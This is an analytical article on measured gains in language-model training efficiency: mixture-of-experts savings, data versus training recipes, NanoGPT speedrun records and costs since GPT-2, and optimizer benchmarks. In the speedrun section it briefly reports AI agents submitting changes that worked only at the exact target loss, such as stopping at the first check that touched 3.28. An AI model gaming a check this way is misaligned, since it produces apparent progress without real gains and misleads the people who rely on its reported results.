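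The estimates of 7x and 20x also describe different designs. Krajewski and colleagues stored 64 times as many expert parameters as each token used, so about 1.6% were active, roughly half the share in the design that Tian and colleagues tested. A sparser model should save more. A reader's comment on *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a LessWrong post about the Gundlach paper, cites similar figures from another study: a 3x saving with one in eight parameters active and a 6x saving with one in 32.

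According to the comment, such models need three and six times as many tokens per active parameter as dense ones to achieve those savings. A comparison that gives both types the same ratio of tokens to active parameters will therefore underestimate the savings from mixture of experts, which could explain some of the lower figures behind the 2x. The need for more tokens also means that a developer who is short of text can't get the full saving.

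If 7x replaced the 2x in the total for 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, and the savings still multiplied, the total would rise from 3,360x to about 11,800x. The higher figure would fit a run of this size with a 2025 design better than one with a 2023 design. It is also unclear whether the savings keep growing as models become sparser. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work in which the benefit dropped sharply beyond 256 experts, and notes that the gains differ widely between tasks. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which extra experts mainly change the constants in the scaling law and leave the exponents unchanged. The saving would then be the same at every compute budget, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, even if 2x is too low.

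## Training data and model recipes from 2019 to 2025, tested in every combination

Most experiments so far changed the model and kept the training text the same. When Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a decade of progress, they took their figure for better datasets, about 3x, from other work. Some researchers think data has contributed far more.

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the best argument for this view comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 family of models. It has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training text, which is more plentiful and much closer to the mathematics, code and exam questions in benchmarks. Millidge also points to how much AI companies spend on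 data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which mainly sell them labelled data, each have revenue of around $1 billion a year.

The Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because training on more text also takes more compute. Epoch AI has a different doubt, because some estimates of yearly progress are very high even though they deliberately exclude models trained on other models' output.

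As a direct test, Millidge suggested training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, with the same compute. Two researchers published a larger experiment of this kind in September 2026.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

A recipe here means everything about training except the text, including the network design, the optimizer, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule. The researchers took one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest is Ultra-FineWeb, about a trillion English tokens. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to pick them out of FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection of web pages.

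The researchers used five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and looked for the best model size at each. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Every run used the same tokenizer and the same input length.

Loss can't serve as the target when the training text changes. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) points out that easier text gives a lower loss whatever its quality. Testing every model on one fixed text doesn't fully solve this, because it favours whichever dataset most resembles the test text. The researchers therefore used loss only to choose the model size for each combination. They compared the combinations by their average score on *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard set of ten multiple-choice tests drawn from popular benchmarks.

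Each saving is 10¹⁹ FLOPs divided by the smallest budget at which the newer method's curve reached the older method's score at 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Newer data needed about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, a saving of 12.0x. A newer recipe needed about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a saving of 3.7x.

The researchers summarise this as 3.24 times more gain from data than from recipes. That figure is the ratio of the two factors, which overstates the difference. On a log scale, data accounts for about 66% of the gain and recipes for 34%.

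### 44x or 15x

If the two savings multiplied, a developer who updated both the recipe and the data would need 44 times less compute. But a direct comparison of the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data showed a saving of only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Saving per year | Range (one standard error) | Over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
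| Newer recipe | 1.24x | 1.19x–1.29x | 3.7x |
| Newer data | 1.51x | 1.45x–1.57x | 12.0x |
| Product of the two | 1.87x | | 44x |
| Both together, measured | 1.57x | 1.49x–1.65x | 15x |

The measured range corresponds to 11x–20x over six years, so even its upper end is less than half the 44x product. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the gap between 44x and 15x is a little over two standard errors. Chance could explain the whole gap, but probably doesn't. The way savings are read off may also widen it, because a lucky score at a small budget counts as reaching the target. Each saving therefore tends to come out slightly too high, and the product includes that error twice.

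The researchers nevertheless describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and fitted a formula that adds a fixed number of points for the recipe to a fixed number for the dataset. This formula explained 88% of the variance in the scores.

This is consistent with the 15x, because effects that add in benchmark points don't necessarily multiply in compute. In the following hypothetical example, newer data and a newer recipe each add exactly 4 points at every budget.

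| Training FLOPs | Old data and recipe | One of them new | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 30 | 34 | 38 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 34 | 38 | 42 |
| 10¹⁸ | 38 | 42 | 46 |
| 10¹⁹ | 42 | 46 | 50 |

With the old data and recipe, a model needs 10¹⁹ FLOPs to score 42. Updating either the data or the recipe cuts that to 10¹⁸, a saving of 10x. Updating both cuts it to 3.2 × 10¹⁷, a saving of 32x rather than the 100x that multiplying the two savings would give, even though the score gains from the two updates add exactly. This is because the old combination gains 8 points from the first tenfold increase in compute but only 4 from the next. Each point therefore corresponds to a smaller multiple of compute at small budgets, where the improved models reach the target.

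When score gains add, the corresponding compute savings multiply only if the old combination's score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. If the score stayed nearly flat at small budgets, as it does when a model is barely better than guessing, the joint saving would be larger than the product of the separate savings.

The 88% is also weaker evidence of independence than it seems. The formula fits 49 scores with 13 adjustable values, and correcting for that lowers the figure to about 84%. Each combination had only one training run, compared with at least three for each point on the curves behind the savings, so the remaining variance is a mixture of noise and real interaction. An interaction between the oldest and newest versions could also be large while contributing little to the variance across the whole grid.

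For a developer who wants the total saving, 15x is the better figure. If both separate savings are measured from the 2019 baseline, a newer recipe saves only 1.25x when the data is already up to date, and newer data saves about 4x when the recipe is already up to date. Averaging over the two orders of updating them gives about 7x for data and about 2.1x for recipes, so data saves more than recipes even if the savings don't multiply.

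### What the ten tests reward

OLMES is a difficult test for models this small. Random guessing would average about 33%, given the number of answer choices. Pythia-1B, a public model trained with more than a hundred times the largest compute budget in this experiment, averages 49%. Most of the 49 combinations probably scored between these two averages, where a difference of a point or two can mean a large difference in compute.

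The tests also favour some kinds of text. Models trained on the Pile, a collection from 2020, scored well below those trained on the older OpenWebText. The Pile combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary proceedings, and the researchers suggest that little of this helps with English multiple-choice questions.

Other experiments support that explanation. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters did better on six common tasks after training on any of several web datasets than after training on the Pile. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, 7-billion-parameter models trained on unselected web text averaged 56.0% on ten benchmarks. The average fell to 52.3% when pages were selected to resemble GitHub code, and to 52.6% when they were selected to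 resemble scientific papers. On a test of programming, the Pile might well have done better than OpenWebText.

Dataset size could also change the ranking. OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens were enough for every budget tested, so its small size was not a disadvantage. A much larger run would have to repeat the data many times, and the researchers expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at that scale.

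By contrast, the newest dataset may be tuned to the OLMES tasks, which would account for part of the 12.0x. Wang and colleagues chose examples of good text for their classifier by adding candidate texts to the last stage of a model's training and keeping those that improved its performance. They then tested models trained on the finished dataset on nine of the ten OLMES tasks. These models averaged 3.6 points more than models trained on unselected FineWeb, and about two thirds of that gain came from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions. Scores on three tests of common sense and everyday physics changed by less than half a point.

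An average saving also hides large differences between tests. In the experiments with selected web text, choosing pages that resembled the benchmarks saved 10.4x in compute on ARC-Easy but only 1.8x on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

The 3.7x figure for recipes depends on how well each recipe was tuned. The researchers tuned the learning rate at five combinations of model size and text length, then used a fitted formula for the rest. For OLMo-2, they used rates its developers had already worked out for small models. If the older recipes were less well tuned, the figure is too high. It could also be too low, because the shared tokenizer and short inputs exclude some real improvements.

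The savings for the Pile and for GPT-NeoX, one of the middle recipes, are extrapolations. GPT-NeoX beat GPT-2 at the smaller budgets but scored below it at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, even though its loss on one web dataset was lower than GPT-2's. The lower score looks like noise in the benchmark. It affects the year-by-year trend more than the 12.0x and 3.7x figures, which compare only the first and last years.

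A data saving of this size has some outside support. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes guesses that better data contributed a factor of about 8 to the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2.

### Filtering at larger scale

The 12.0x saving may not hold for large models, because the best way to select data changes with compute. A small training run uses only a tiny part of the web, so it does best with the most useful pages. A large run uses up those pages and has to repeat them. The top 10% of one 6.3-trillion-token web collection is 630 billion tokens. Developers of current models often train on 15 trillion tokens or more, which would mean going through that selection about 24 times.

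Strict filtering can lose its advantage even before any text is repeated. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared four filtering levels without repetition, and the best share of text to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOPs to a projected 30% at 10²³. In the paper's fitted formula, the percentage kept is 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, where C is training compute. Extrapolated, this reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, less than the largest current runs use. But the scaling experiments stopped at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and the paper cautions that the curve may bend near 100%. The best share also rose much more slowly when model size was fixed and only the amount of text grew.

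In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared an unfiltered random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, repeating the text many times, and measured the loss on three fixed collections of cleaner text. Most of the filters helped at the smallest model size, but from 330 million parameters up, the unfiltered sample gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions once training was long enough.

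The unfiltered sample did better partly because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, but it still did better when Mohri and colleagues increased the filtered set to 100 million. They also tried adding documents with the words shuffled into random order, and most of these additions improved the 330-million-parameter model, given enough training. They suggest that a large model has the capacity to learn from poor text without confusing it with good text, while a small one does not.

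For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, they project that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered version, at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current runs, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. In one version of the projection, which assumes 600 tokens per parameter, a 10³⁰-FLOP run would train a model with 17 trillion parameters and read the whole archive about 42 times. The projection also extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to an archive 24,000 times larger. It is good evidence that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, but it doesn't reliably show when the benefit disappears.

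Forethought uses the result as an example of a saving that shrinks as compute grows. But filtering still helps at the scales tested directly. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports significant gains on eight tasks for Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens. In the benchmark-matching experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion selected tokens averaged 66.5%, compared with 63.3% without selection. That run used about 6,000 times the largest compute budget in the 2026 comparison of recipes and datasets.

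A large developer probably still needs a filter, but a looser one. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) similarly recommends filtering at scale to remove bad text rather than to pick out a tiny excellent subset, which would lack variety.

Public datasets may not reflect this, because their designers often test them on small models. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) acknowledges that most of its experiments were small and that more realistic ones could give better guidance. The ranking of two datasets can even reverse with longer training. Wang and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, beat the full collection on the HellaSwag test after 8 billion tokens of training, but after 380 billion the full collection was ahead on HellaSwag and several other tests.

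### Recipes that make larger runs possible

The two researchers think the main contribution of work on model design was to make larger training runs possible, not to save compute at a given size, so they warn against concluding from their results that it mattered little. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long to be feasible. They credit mixture of experts, sparse attention, better normalization and FlashAttention with easing these problems.

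This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. Its closest evidence is that their version of the GPT-3 recipe trained unstably on the Pile, even at these small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues found that, as compute grows, older and modern Transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the ordinary saving from a newer recipe may stay small. The benefit of being able to train at all would show up only in runs far larger than 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

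Most of the newer datasets are different selections from the same archive of web pages, so the gains from better selection are limited by a fixed stock of text. The experiment didn't include text written by models or by paid experts, which Millidge credits with much of the recent progress.

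## Training a GPT-2-class model: speed records and cost reductions since 2019

The comparison of yearly recipes and datasets tested each recipe as a whole, while the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows a recipe improving one change at a time. Using the same text and chips, contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 77 seconds in June 2026. Other estimates start from OpenAI's original 2019 GPT-2 and give total gains of about 75x, 600x and 707x, which differ mainly because they use different dates, units and baselines.

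### Rules and records

The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) require entrants to train a model on eight NVIDIA H100 chips until its loss on held-out FineWeb text is 3.28 or less. Entrants can change the network, the optimizer, the batch size and the length of the passages, but not the stream of training text. Because the loss varies between runs, they must repeat the run enough times to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss meets the target.

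The baseline is llm.c, a program with which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 10 billion tokens. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes the original run on eight A100s, the previous generation of chips. On H100s it takes 45 minutes. These are some of the early records:

| Record | Date | Minutes | Main change | Saving over previous record | Total saving |
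|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 | llm.c baseline | | 1x |
| 2 | June 2024 | 31.4 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 1.43x | 1.4x |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimizer | 1.26x | 1.8x |
| 5 | October 2024 | 15.2 | Several changes to the network | 1.47x | 3.0x |
| 7 | October 2024 | 12.0 | Newer version of PyTorch | 1.09x | 3.8x |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 | FlexAttention | 1.43x | 8.9x |
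| 19 | January 2025 | 3.14 | 8-bit numbers in the last layer, smaller changes | 1.08x | 14x |

According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by autumn. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records by March 2026, when the time reached 1.43 minutes, a 31x saving. Wang (2026) reported in June that an automated research system from the company Recursive had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, bringing the total saving to 35x.

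### Why the ratios multiply exactly

Each record's saving is the previous time divided by the new time. Multiplying them gives (45/31.4) × (31.4/24.9) × (24.9/22.3) and so on down to 1.43. Every intermediate time cancels, so the product is 45/1.43, or 31x, even if half the techniques do the same job. (One rule change slightly breaks the chain. Stricter timing added 3.8 seconds to record 21 with no change in method, and without that penalty the savings multiply to 32x.)

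The 31x figure is a sound measurement of the techniques' combined effect, but because they were added in sequence, each technique's separate factor holds only for that order. The record history includes no tests of later techniques without the earlier ones, so it can't show which techniques have independent effects.

How much a technique saves depends on the recipe it is added to. A Yale student who blogs as djdumpling and two classmates tried about two dozen ideas, many from recent papers, on top of the spring 2026 record, and most made the result worse. When they let the model learn how sharply each attention head should focus, training returned every head to its old setting within 200 steps, because other parts of the recipe already made that adjustment. Several newer optimizers needed more than 1,500 steps to take effect, which is longer than the whole run. Halving the width of the feed-forward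 step saved about 13 seconds but left the loss 0.04 above the target. Multiplying the published savings of these techniques into the total would have overstated the compute saved.

The one success was exclusive self-attention, which removes from a token's attention output the part that repeats the token's own information. The published version, applied at full strength to three layers, just missed the target loss. The group then let the model learn a separate strength for each attention head and applied the technique to six layers. This lowered the loss enough to cut 30 of the 1,440 training steps. Running fewer steps would have saved 1.64 seconds on their test machine, but the extra operations added 1.09 seconds. The net gain was 0.7%, and the official record became 81.2 seconds.

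### Where the 31x came from

METR used an AI coding tool to help sort the 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries account for 6.7x, ideas adapted from existing work for 3.0x, and ideas invented during the speedrun for 1.6x. The three factors multiply to 32x, which matches the total apart from rounding.

METR also sorted the records by how non-obvious each idea was. Shallow ideas, such as installing a newer library, and moderate ones, which take some expertise to adapt, together account for about 21x. Deep ideas and breakthroughs, including Muon, account for the remaining factor of about 1.5x. The labels describe what the contributor did rather than the work behind it. For example, record 12 cut the time by 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a sophisticated library written by someone else.

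The order of the records also affects this breakdown. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Imported ideas therefore improved a poorly optimized program, while most inventions improved one that dozens of people had already tuned.

In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated how much labour the gains took, using interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates for the other records. Before record 19, each 1% improvement cost about $200 in labour. After it, each 1% took about 16 hours, or $2,500, and that cost stayed roughly steady while training time fell by another 57%. No single later record saved more than 8%. In total, the 33x saving reached by April 2026 took an estimated 1,650 hours, or $250,000. The estimate leaves out the research behind the imported ideas, and this omission is probably the main reason the early gains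 look so cheap.

METR also had AI agents continue from record 78, with up to $10,000 of computing per run. The two best agents achieved real savings of 1% and 1.5%. The speedrun's maintainer would have rejected some of their other changes because they worked only at the exact target, such as stopping at the first check where the loss touched 3.28, or freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of it. If accepted, such small savings could add up over a long series of records, so the strict review also matters for the total.

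### FLOPs saved and transfer to larger models

The speedrun measures time, not FLOPs. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used AI tools to estimate each record's training FLOPs. Non-FLOP improvements contributed only about 1.1x to the speedup over the whole competition, and FLOP savings contributed the remaining 28x or so.

Jordan's token counts support this. By early 2025, training time had fallen 15x and training tokens had fallen 13.7x, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. Since the model stayed about the same size, the time per token fell only about 1.1x.

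The 1.1x must be a net figure, because the PyTorch upgrade saved 1.09x and storing intermediate values as 16-bit numbers saved 1.05x, which multiply to 1.15x. Other changes presumably cut FLOPs but made the remaining ones run more slowly. The baseline also left little room for software gains, because llm.c already had FlashAttention and other optimizations in 2024. Gundlach notes that such gains may have been much larger before then.

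Gundlach puts the rate of progress at 1.61x a year, which is the seventh root of 28. This spreads the speedrun's saving over 2019 to 2026, although the competition began only in 2024. A 31x saving over the competition's 22 months is about 6.6x a year. The longer period is more reasonable because many early records applied techniques that researchers had published since GPT-2. But the choice of starting year affects the result far more than any measurement error.

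The rate is close to the 1.58x a year that Gundlach derives for small training runs between 2012 and 2023. The match is partly a coincidence, because the 1.58x figure includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the speedrun starts with a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, the earlier component experiments imply a saving of 2.85x and the speedrun's rate implies 6.77x. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks don't work in larger models, that contributors have tuned for this one benchmark, and that the earlier experiments missed some real improvements.

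A medium track starts from the 350-million-parameter GPT-2 and has a target loss of 2.92. Its contributors adopted most of the small track's techniques in a single step, so the record history does not show how much each technique contributed. The overall gains look similar on the two tracks, though slightly larger for the small model.

Jordan also scaled the October 2024 version of the speedrun up to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. Training cost $233, and the model matched the largest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short passage. Karpathy's llm.c run at that size cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At 124 million parameters, the same generation of the speedrun was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than llm.c. Most of the gain therefore remained when the model was twelve times larger, although the two tests used different targets. Jordan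 expects some of the techniques to fail at larger scales, especially those that impose extra structure on the network.

### The same method on tables

*Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) sets up a similar competition for models that make predictions from tables of data. The target is the average score of a random forest, an older standard method, on 38 classification tasks. Eight improvements cut the training time on one NVIDIA L40S chip from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81x speedup.

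The improved model also needs 22x fewer synthetic training tables, so the time per table fell by 3.7x. The time per token in the NanoGPT speedrun had fallen by only about 1.1x by early 2025. The baselines explain much of the difference. The tabular baseline used 32-bit numbers throughout and a slow implementation of attention. The biggest single step, a 5.4x saving, fixed both and also changed the learning rate and network width. An 81x saving from such a baseline doesn't show that the techniques behind it are better than those behind the 31x saving.

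Here too, a technique can save data without saving as much time. Muon cut the number of tables by 1.8x but the training time by only 1.4x. Öztürk and colleagues also trained the improved model for about 71 minutes, and it scored about 0.82, compared with 0.807 for the baseline after a similar time, so the gain extends beyond the speedrun's target.

### Three totals since 2019

The speedrun's baseline is a 2024 program, so its 31x leaves out earlier progress. The following estimates go back to the original GPT-2:

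| Estimate by | Older cost | Newer cost | Measured in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | $50,000 in 2019 | $672 in 2024 | Dollars | 75x |
| Karpathy | $43,000 in 2019 | $73 in January 2026 | Dollars | 600x |
| Whitfill | GPT-2 training in 2019 | NanoGPT speedrun in 2026 | Time on fixed hardware | 707x |

The dollar estimates are for the largest GPT-2. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (January 2026), Karpathy based the original training cost on 32 of Google's TPU v3 units running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. The new model, trained with a compact program called nanochat, took about three hours on eight H100s, which together rent for about $24 an hour. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy says the cost is falling about 2.5x a year.

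The 75x and 600x totals differ mostly because they end at different dates. The $672 run is Karpathy's own 2024 replication with llm.c, which took 24 hours on eight H100s. Jordan prices the same run at $576, using a lower rental rate. Going from $672 to $73 is a further 9.2x reduction, which comes from 7.9x less time and a slightly lower price per hour. The totals therefore track the same decline in cost up to different dates, except that they start from different 2019 prices and the target changed. The 2024 run had to match GPT-2 on HellaSwag, while nanochat has to match it on CORE, an average over 22 tests.

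Progress since January has made the 600x figure out of date. nanochat's *Leaderboard* shows the training time falling from 3.04 hours to 1.80 by 9 March 2026. At $24 an hour, the 1.80-hour run costs $43, about 1,000x less than the original cost.

### Hardware prices and number formats

Gundlach divides the 75x into about 10x from cheaper hardware, 3x from fewer FLOPs, and a remainder of 2.25x from software and better use of the chips. (The stated inputs leave 2.5x.) The hardware factor looks too high because it is based on 1,979 trillion operations a second for an H100, against 420 trillion for the TPU. The H100 reaches that speed only with 8-bit numbers, or with 16-bit numbers when half the weights are zero. Its rated speed for ordinary 16-bit training is about 989 trillion, which cuts the hardware gain from 11x to 5.5x and raises the remainder to about 4.5x.

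The same correction helps with Karpathy's 600x, because the cost of a run follows a simple formula:

cost = training FLOPs / (rated FLOPs per dollar × utilization)

Utilization is again the share of the chips' rated speed that the run achieves. The cost is a product, so the saving splits exactly into three factors. Rated FLOPs per dollar rose 6.3x from the TPU at $8 an hour to the H100 at $3 an hour. The log of the $73 run records 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which implies a utilization of 50%.

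GPT-2's training FLOPs are uncertain because OpenAI never published the number of passes over the data. Karpathy puts the total at 100 billion tokens, or roughly ten passes. Epoch AI considers 12 passes most likely but uses 20 as an average over the possibilities. One paper suggests there could have been as many as 100 passes, but that would have taken more FLOPs than the 32 TPU units could perform in 168 hours at full speed.

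In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes divides the 600x differently, into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from software optimizations and 8x from better data. The table compares his split with the exact formula under two assumptions about GPT-2.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's split | If GPT-2 saw 100 billion tokens | If GPT-2 made 20 passes |
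|---|---|---|---|
| Rated FLOPs per dollar | 6x | 6.3x | 6.3x |
| Utilization | 2.5x | 4.5x | 2.1x |
| Fewer training FLOPs | 5 × 8 = 40x | 21x | 44x |
| Total | 600x | 589x | 589x |

Only the hardware factor in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rests on a measured trend, Epoch AI's estimate that FLOPs per dollar grow by 30% a year. This compounds to 6.3x over seven years, which agrees with the prices above. The other factors are guesses. Byrnes bases the 5x loosely on published component experiments and says he didn't check the split in detail. Because the factors have to multiply to the known total of 600x, matching that total is not evidence that each factor is right.

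Still, the guesses are fairly close if GPT-2 made 20 passes. The 2024 replication helps separate the effects of data and algorithms because it used FineWeb-Edu, the same text collection as the $73 run. It needed about 30 billion tokens. If GPT-2 saw 100 billion, changing the data and ending repeated passes saved 3.3x, and later improvements to the training recipe saved another 6.2x in FLOPs. If GPT-2 made 20 passes, the data factor rises to about 7x, close to Byrnes's 8x. Much of the saving he credits to better text could therefore come from not repeating the same text. This split is approximate because the target changed from HellaSwag to CORE.

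### Time on fixed hardware

Whitfill's 707x excludes savings from cheaper chips, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by the 600x or to treat the two figures as confirming each other. METR, which cites the 707x, says it includes speed gains from 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention. METR also attributes to Whitfill and Gundlach a similar rate of FLOP savings, 1.6x to 1.7x a year. Over seven years, that rate compounds to 27x to 41x, so running the same FLOPs faster would account for the remaining 17x to 26x.

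That remainder is far larger than Gundlach's 1.1x because the 1.1x starts from llm.c in 2024, which already had most of those software gains. It is also larger than the 2x to 4.5x rise in utilization behind the 600x. Number formats could explain the difference. An H100 is rated about 15 times faster for 16-bit numbers than for ordinary 32-bit ones. If the fixed-hardware estimate starts from a 32-bit program, it includes that whole difference as a software improvement. The dollar comparison uses 16-bit rated speeds for both chips, so it doesn't include the format change as a saving.

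### Data and the choice of target

Gundlach gives another total that includes data. Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2 matched its HellaSwag score with fewer than 10 billion tokens, about a tenth of what the original may have used. Multiplying this 10x by the speedrun's 30x gives 300x, or about 2.2x a year. The 300x is a product estimate whose factors use different targets, HellaSwag score for the 10x and FineWeb loss for the 30x.

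Gundlach attributes only 2x to 4x of the 10x to higher-quality text at a fixed dataset size, and the rest to using the data better, with fewer repeated passes and an amount of text better suited to the model's size. FineWeb-Edu may also simply resemble HellaSwag more than GPT-2's training text did. The 12x data saving from the comparison of recipes and datasets is larger, but it comes from other datasets and tests.

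nanochat's later records show how specific a data saving can be. Karpathy tried several times to replace FineWeb-Edu, with FineWeb and two other well-known collections, and each attempt made the result worse. In March 2026, a switch to NVIDIA's ClimbMix gave an immediate gain. Together with a smaller model, it cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a saving of 1.37x. An automated search for better settings then reduced it to 1.80 hours. The search used a model half as deep, and its changes carried over to the full-size one, although Karpathy had earlier found that some settings tuned on small models don't transfer.

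CORE scores are also noisy, which limits how precisely these savings can be estimated. Karpathy ran the 2.02-hour setup seven times and got scores from 0.251 to 0.268. The average was 0.2571, just above GPT-2's 0.2565, but three of the runs fell short. The $73 run's listed score of 0.2585 beat GPT-2's by only 0.002, much less than the 0.017 spread across those seven runs.

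## Optimizers compared with a properly tuned baseline

In the speedrun, switching to the optimizer Muon cut training time by a factor of 1.26. Papers have claimed speedups of about 2x over AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, for Muon and many other new optimizers, but comparisons with a carefully tuned AdamW usually find 1.1x to 1.4x.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, calculates the gradient after each batch of training text. The gradient measures how much the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and SGD moves every parameter in proportion to it. SGD usually adds momentum, an average over recent gradients that smooths out noise. AdamW also tracks how large each parameter's gradients have been and divides the update by that size, so parameters with small gradients still make progress. It also shrinks the weights slightly at every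 step, which is called weight decay. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, evening out the update so that it changes the matrix about equally in all directions instead of mostly in a few. SOAP and Shampoo also work on whole matrices, but keep running statistics for each one. Every optimizer has settings that someone must choose, and the most important is the learning rate.

### How a weak baseline inflates a saving

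Suppose a team tunes its new optimizer and compares it with AdamW at settings copied from an older paper. If better settings would have made AdamW 2x faster, a measured saving of 2x means the new optimizer saves nothing over a tuned AdamW. The true saving is the measured saving divided by the saving from tuning the baseline.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that changing only the learning rate in OpenAI's 2020 recipe for GPT-3 made a model with about 100 million parameters train up to 2x faster. Several papers that claimed a 2x speedup for a new optimizer had used the original recipe for their AdamW baseline.

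Giving both optimizers the same settings isn't fair either. Lion, for example, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) tested a version of Muon whose weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. It saved 1.52x over ordinary Muon at shared settings, but only 1.03x after both were tuned. The shared weight decay had been too strong for both versions and had hurt ordinary Muon more. These models had only 1.9 million active parameters. At 15 million, 21% of the advantage in loss remained after tuning, compared with 10% for the smaller models, though the 21% figure comes from one run per setting.

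### Ten rivals against a tuned AdamW

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

They tuned every optimizer in three stages. In six of the smaller set-ups, they varied one setting at a time and kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, stopping when no change did. For AdamW, this covered eight settings, including the batch size. In six more set-ups, they retuned only the settings whose best values shifted with scale. Finally, they fitted formulas to the best values and used them to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the settings from the formulas gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found.

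Tuning can matter as much as the choice of optimizer. In one of the small set-ups, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. On the loss curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small Transformers, achieving the same reduction by scaling alone would take about 1.3x the compute.

Wen and colleagues calculated each saving by estimating how much text AdamW would need to reach the rival optimizer's final loss. This method leaves out the optimizer's own arithmetic, which the researchers put at under 10% of a training step when implemented efficiently.

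| Optimizer | Claimed saving | Measured, up to 520M parameters | Measured, 1.2B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2x | about 1.3x | about 1.1x |
| SOAP | 1.4x | about 1.3x | about 1.1x |
| MARS | 2x | under 1.2x | not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2x | under 1.2x | not tested |
| Sophia | 2x | no significant saving | not tested |

The largest saving in any set-up was 1.4x, for the smallest model. SOAP's original claim held up best, and its inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately. At 1.2 billion parameters, a minor variant of AdamW with a different form of momentum did about as well as Muon. At that size, the savings also no longer improved benchmark scores. With eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon 67.0%. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

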